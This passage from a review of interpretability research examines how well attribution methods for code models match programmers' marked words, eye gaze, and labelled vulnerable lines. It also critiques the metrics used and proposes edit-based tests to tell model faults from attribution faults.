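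Models whose attributions matched programmers more closely did not write better code. CodeParrot solved the fewest tasks, 3.6%, but had the best match of any model, 61% for the top 10 tokens using last-layer attention. GPT-4 solved 67%. Using BERT replacement, Kou and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched programmers least, and they suggest that very large models may have developed a different way of reasoning. With SHAP, however, GPT-4 had the best match of the six models for both the top 5 and the top 10 tokens, by small margins.

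Kou and colleagues recommend the last layer for attention-based scores because it usually had the best average, but the results differed by model. For the top 5 tokens in the writing stage, the last layer did better than the first on CodeGen (27% against 9%) and CodeParrot (49% against 39%), but worse on PolyCoder (29% against 38%) and InCoder (38% against 41%).

CodeGen's 9% is well below chance, and GPT-J's first layer scored only 7%. The attention sink could explain these low scores. Many descriptions begin with "Write a function to", and a head that puts most of its weight on the start of the text would rank those words above the ones that define the task.

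### Explaining errors in generated code

Kou and colleagues next examined 211 incorrect solutions, 172 from CodeGen and 39 from GPT-4, using the scores from BERT replacement. They found that five patterns could explain 57 of the errors, or 27%:

| Pattern | Errors |
|---|---|
| A word had a high score, but the model turned it into the wrong code | 25 |
| A property had a low score | 13 |
| A data type had a low score | 7 |
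| A condition had a low score | 6 |
| An operation had a low score | 6 |

In the most common pattern, the relevant word scores highly but the code is still wrong. For example, when asked for the nth Bell number, CodeGen gave "bell" a high score but wrote a function that calculates factorials. Excluding this group leaves 32 errors, or 15% of the sample. In one of them, the task was to match an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s, but CodeGen's code required at least one "b". None of its highest-scoring tokens came from the phrase that allows zero.

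This is a convincing example, but Kou and colleagues did not check how often correct solutions show the same patterns. The scores miss many marked words, so some correct solutions probably also have low scores for important words. The patterns also explained a much smaller share of the stronger model's errors, 3 of 39 for GPT-4 compared with 54 of 172 for CodeGen.

In a user study, 22 students rated from 1 to 7 how well highlighted words matched their own attention on eight tasks that CodeGen had attempted. SHAP's highlights averaged 5.1, Gradient×Input's 4.6 and an attention-based method's 3.6. Yet across the full dataset, SHAP's top 10 tokens for CodeGen matched the words marked in advance less well than Gradient×Input's did (41% against 49%). Marking words in advance and rating highlights afterwards can therefore favour different methods, although eight tasks are too few to be sure. After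 seeing the explanations, 14 of the 22 students said they still did not trust the model.

### Where programmers look

*Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (Li, McMillan and colleagues, 2024) compared SHAP scores with eye-tracking data from 27 programmers who read Java methods and wrote a summary of each. The comparison covered 68 methods and six model setups: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 with and without examples of human summaries, StarCoder, Code Llama and a smaller transformer. The researchers ranked the parts of each method by how long programmers looked at them and, separately, by SHAP score.

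For every model, the SHAP and gaze rankings had a statistically significant correlation on at most 22% of the methods. Some of these correlations were positive and others negative, and their averages were slightly below zero. Showing GPT-3.5 human summaries made its own summaries more like them but did not bring its SHAP scores closer to the programmers' gaze. Summaries were no better when the scores were closer to the gaze, but this test used only the cases with a significant correlation, so it could easily have missed an effect.

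The models' SHAP scores agreed much better with one another, with average correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 where they were significant. This may be because the models rely on similar parts of the code, or because SHAP favours certain kinds of token in any model, for instance those that damage the program more when hidden. Li and colleagues say their results could mean either that SHAP is a poor measure of what the models use or that models and people reason about code differently. Follow-up attention had matched eye movements better, but on a different task.

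Programmers also differ from one another in where they look. In *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, Su and McMillan (2026) compared each programmer's gaze with that of the others in the same study. The correlations were 0.38 and 0.53 in two studies where programmers described Java code, and 0.21 in one where they looked for bugs in C. We can't expect a model's attribution to match one programmer much better than other programmers do. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over about ten programmers per method, so individual differences probably don't fully explain their result.

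Su and McMillan also trained a small language model to make its attention weights match people's gaze. Its correlation with programmers was 0.45 and 0.48 in the two Java studies and 0.25 in the C study. In two of the three studies, it matched programmers better than they matched each other. The model's input included the words that programmers had looked at, which made the task easier. *EyeLayer* (2026) similarly builds gaze patterns into models that summarise code. When training rewards a model for resembling human gaze, the resemblance is weak evidence of which code determines the model's output.

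### Lines that contain the bug

For vulnerability detectors, the standard can be the faulty code itself. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, measured how much the lines that an attribution highlights overlap with the lines labelled vulnerable. They add up the token scores in each line $l$ and rescale the sums to get a score $r_l$ between 0 and 1. The overlap, which they call detection alignment, is

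$$\mathrm{DA}=\frac{\sum_l\min(r_l,g_l)}{\sum_l\max(r_l,g_l)}$$

where $g_l$ is 1 for a vulnerable line and 0 for any other. A perfect match gives 1. If the detector misses a vulnerable function, the overlap for that function counts as 0.

They tested three transformers: CodeBERT, CodeT5 and LineVul, which uses its first-layer attention to show users the suspect lines. The table covers detectors trained on BigVul or Devign. They tested all of them on BigVul, whose labels include line numbers.

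| Detector | Training data | F1 | First-layer attention | Last-layer attention | AttnLRP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | BigVul | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| LineVul | BigVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| CodeT5 | BigVul | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| CodeBERT | Devign | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| LineVul | Devign | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
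| CodeT5 | Devign | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |

LineVul reached an F1 score of 0.91, but with an overlap of only about 0.09 to 0.12. Pintore and colleagues conclude that the detectors' correct answers depend mostly on lines that don't contain the vulnerability.

The overlap measure is strict, though. Suppose a function has 20 lines and one is vulnerable. If an attribution gives that line a score of 1 and each of the others 0.2, it clearly points to the right line, but the overlap is only

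$$\frac{1}{1+19\times0.2}=0.21$$

The study doesn't report the overlap that random scores would produce, so it is hard to judge how poor 0.1 is. The models also processed only the first 510 tokens of each function. Of the roughly 1,000 vulnerable test functions, 426 were longer than that, and the vulnerable line may have been cut off in some of them.

The detector with the highest overlap in the table, 0.138, had an F1 score of 0.10. Calling every function vulnerable would give about the same score, because only about 1 in 18 test functions was vulnerable. An overlap near 0.1 may therefore be typical of these attributions whether the detector is good or bad.

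In one example, CodeBERT, trained on Devign, correctly classified a function as vulnerable. The function used `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits into the space available. But the model's first-layer attention gave the `strcpy` line a score of only 0.35 and gave higher scores to other lines, including a later call to `memcpy`, which copies a specified number of bytes. Among the 10,018 vulnerable functions in Devign, `memcpy` appears in 766 and `strcpy` in only 36. Pintore and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability.

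This is possible, but the counts cover only vulnerable functions. If `memcpy` is just as common in functions without vulnerabilities, it would not help the model distinguish the two groups. The example also relies on first-layer attention, which may not show what determined the answer. A more direct test would be to rewrite the `memcpy` call as an equivalent loop and run the detector again.

### Three explanations for a mismatch

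When an attribution disagrees with programmers or bug labels, the model may have relied on irrelevant code, the attribution may have misrepresented what the model used, or the programmers' marks or bug labels may be incomplete. A programmer might not mark a word that the rest of the description already implies. A bug label might cover only the line that copies data into a buffer, although the line that sets the buffer's size also helps determine whether the copy overflows.

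The comparisons by Kou, Li, Pintore and their colleagues cannot separate these explanations. Pintore and colleagues used several attribution methods, so a fault in just one of them is less likely to have caused the low overlap. But the methods could share a weakness, and the labels were the same for all of them. Pintore and colleagues suggest testing attribution quality separately to find out whether the model or the attribution is at fault.

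Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, came closer to separating them by also changing the code. They studied seven detectors based on recurrent or graph networks. When they fixed bugs by hand, the detectors still called many of the repaired functions vulnerable. The detectors made fewer such mistakes on functions with the original developers' fixes, which suggests that they had learned what those fixes look like without understanding the bugs. This test doesn't use attributions, so an unfaithful attribution can't explain the result. The tests of signal awareness also suggest this conclusion, and Das and colleagues' edits support it for detectors that include LineVul.

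Cheng and colleagues also showed that an attribution can score well on fidelity, which measures how well the highlighted code accounts for the prediction, and still miss the bug. For one detector, fidelity was 74% to 92%, but the highlighted code covered only 7% to 64% of the lines that trigger the vulnerability.

A study could separate the explanations more fully by editing each function where the attribution and the label disagree. One copy would fix the bug and leave the highlighted lines alone. Another would keep the bug but rewrite the highlighted lines so that they do the same thing in a different way. The detector's answers would then suggest an explanation:

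| After fixing the bug | After rewriting the highlighted lines | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still vulnerable | Healthy | The detector relied on irrelevant code, and the attribution found it |
| Healthy | Still vulnerable | The detector relied on the bug, and the attribution missed it |
| Healthy | Healthy | The detector needed both, and the label may be incomplete |
| Still vulnerable | Still vulnerable | Other code was enough for the answer |

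In the third case, a programmer would still have to check whether the highlighted lines contribute to the bug. The last case doesn't settle the question, because several clues might each be enough on their own. Planting a clue in the training data, as Bastings and colleagues did for text, would help settle it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that human explanations alone can't show what a model relies on.

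### Evidence from newer models

Most of these comparisons used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Some later studies used newer models but addressed different questions. *CodeCircuit* used attribution graphs to predict errors in code written by Gemma-2-2B. The FeatureSHAP tests needed no human standard because they used only insertions that left the output unchanged. But when Vitale and colleagues inserted text from another task, only 54 to 210 of the 1,140 code-generation prompts were usable, depending on the model, mostly because the insertion changed the code generated for the other prompts.

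Su and McMillan also asked GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 to predict the next five words a programmer would look at while reading code. About 4% to 5% of their predictions were right, compared with 22% for the small model trained on gaze. These results measure how well the models predict people's behaviour, not which code the models use themselves.

Someone who only needs to find the faulty line may not need an attribution. *X-LocVul* (2026) treats locating a vulnerability as a separate task from detecting one. Its model generates the suspect lines directly, and the system then matches them to the source code.
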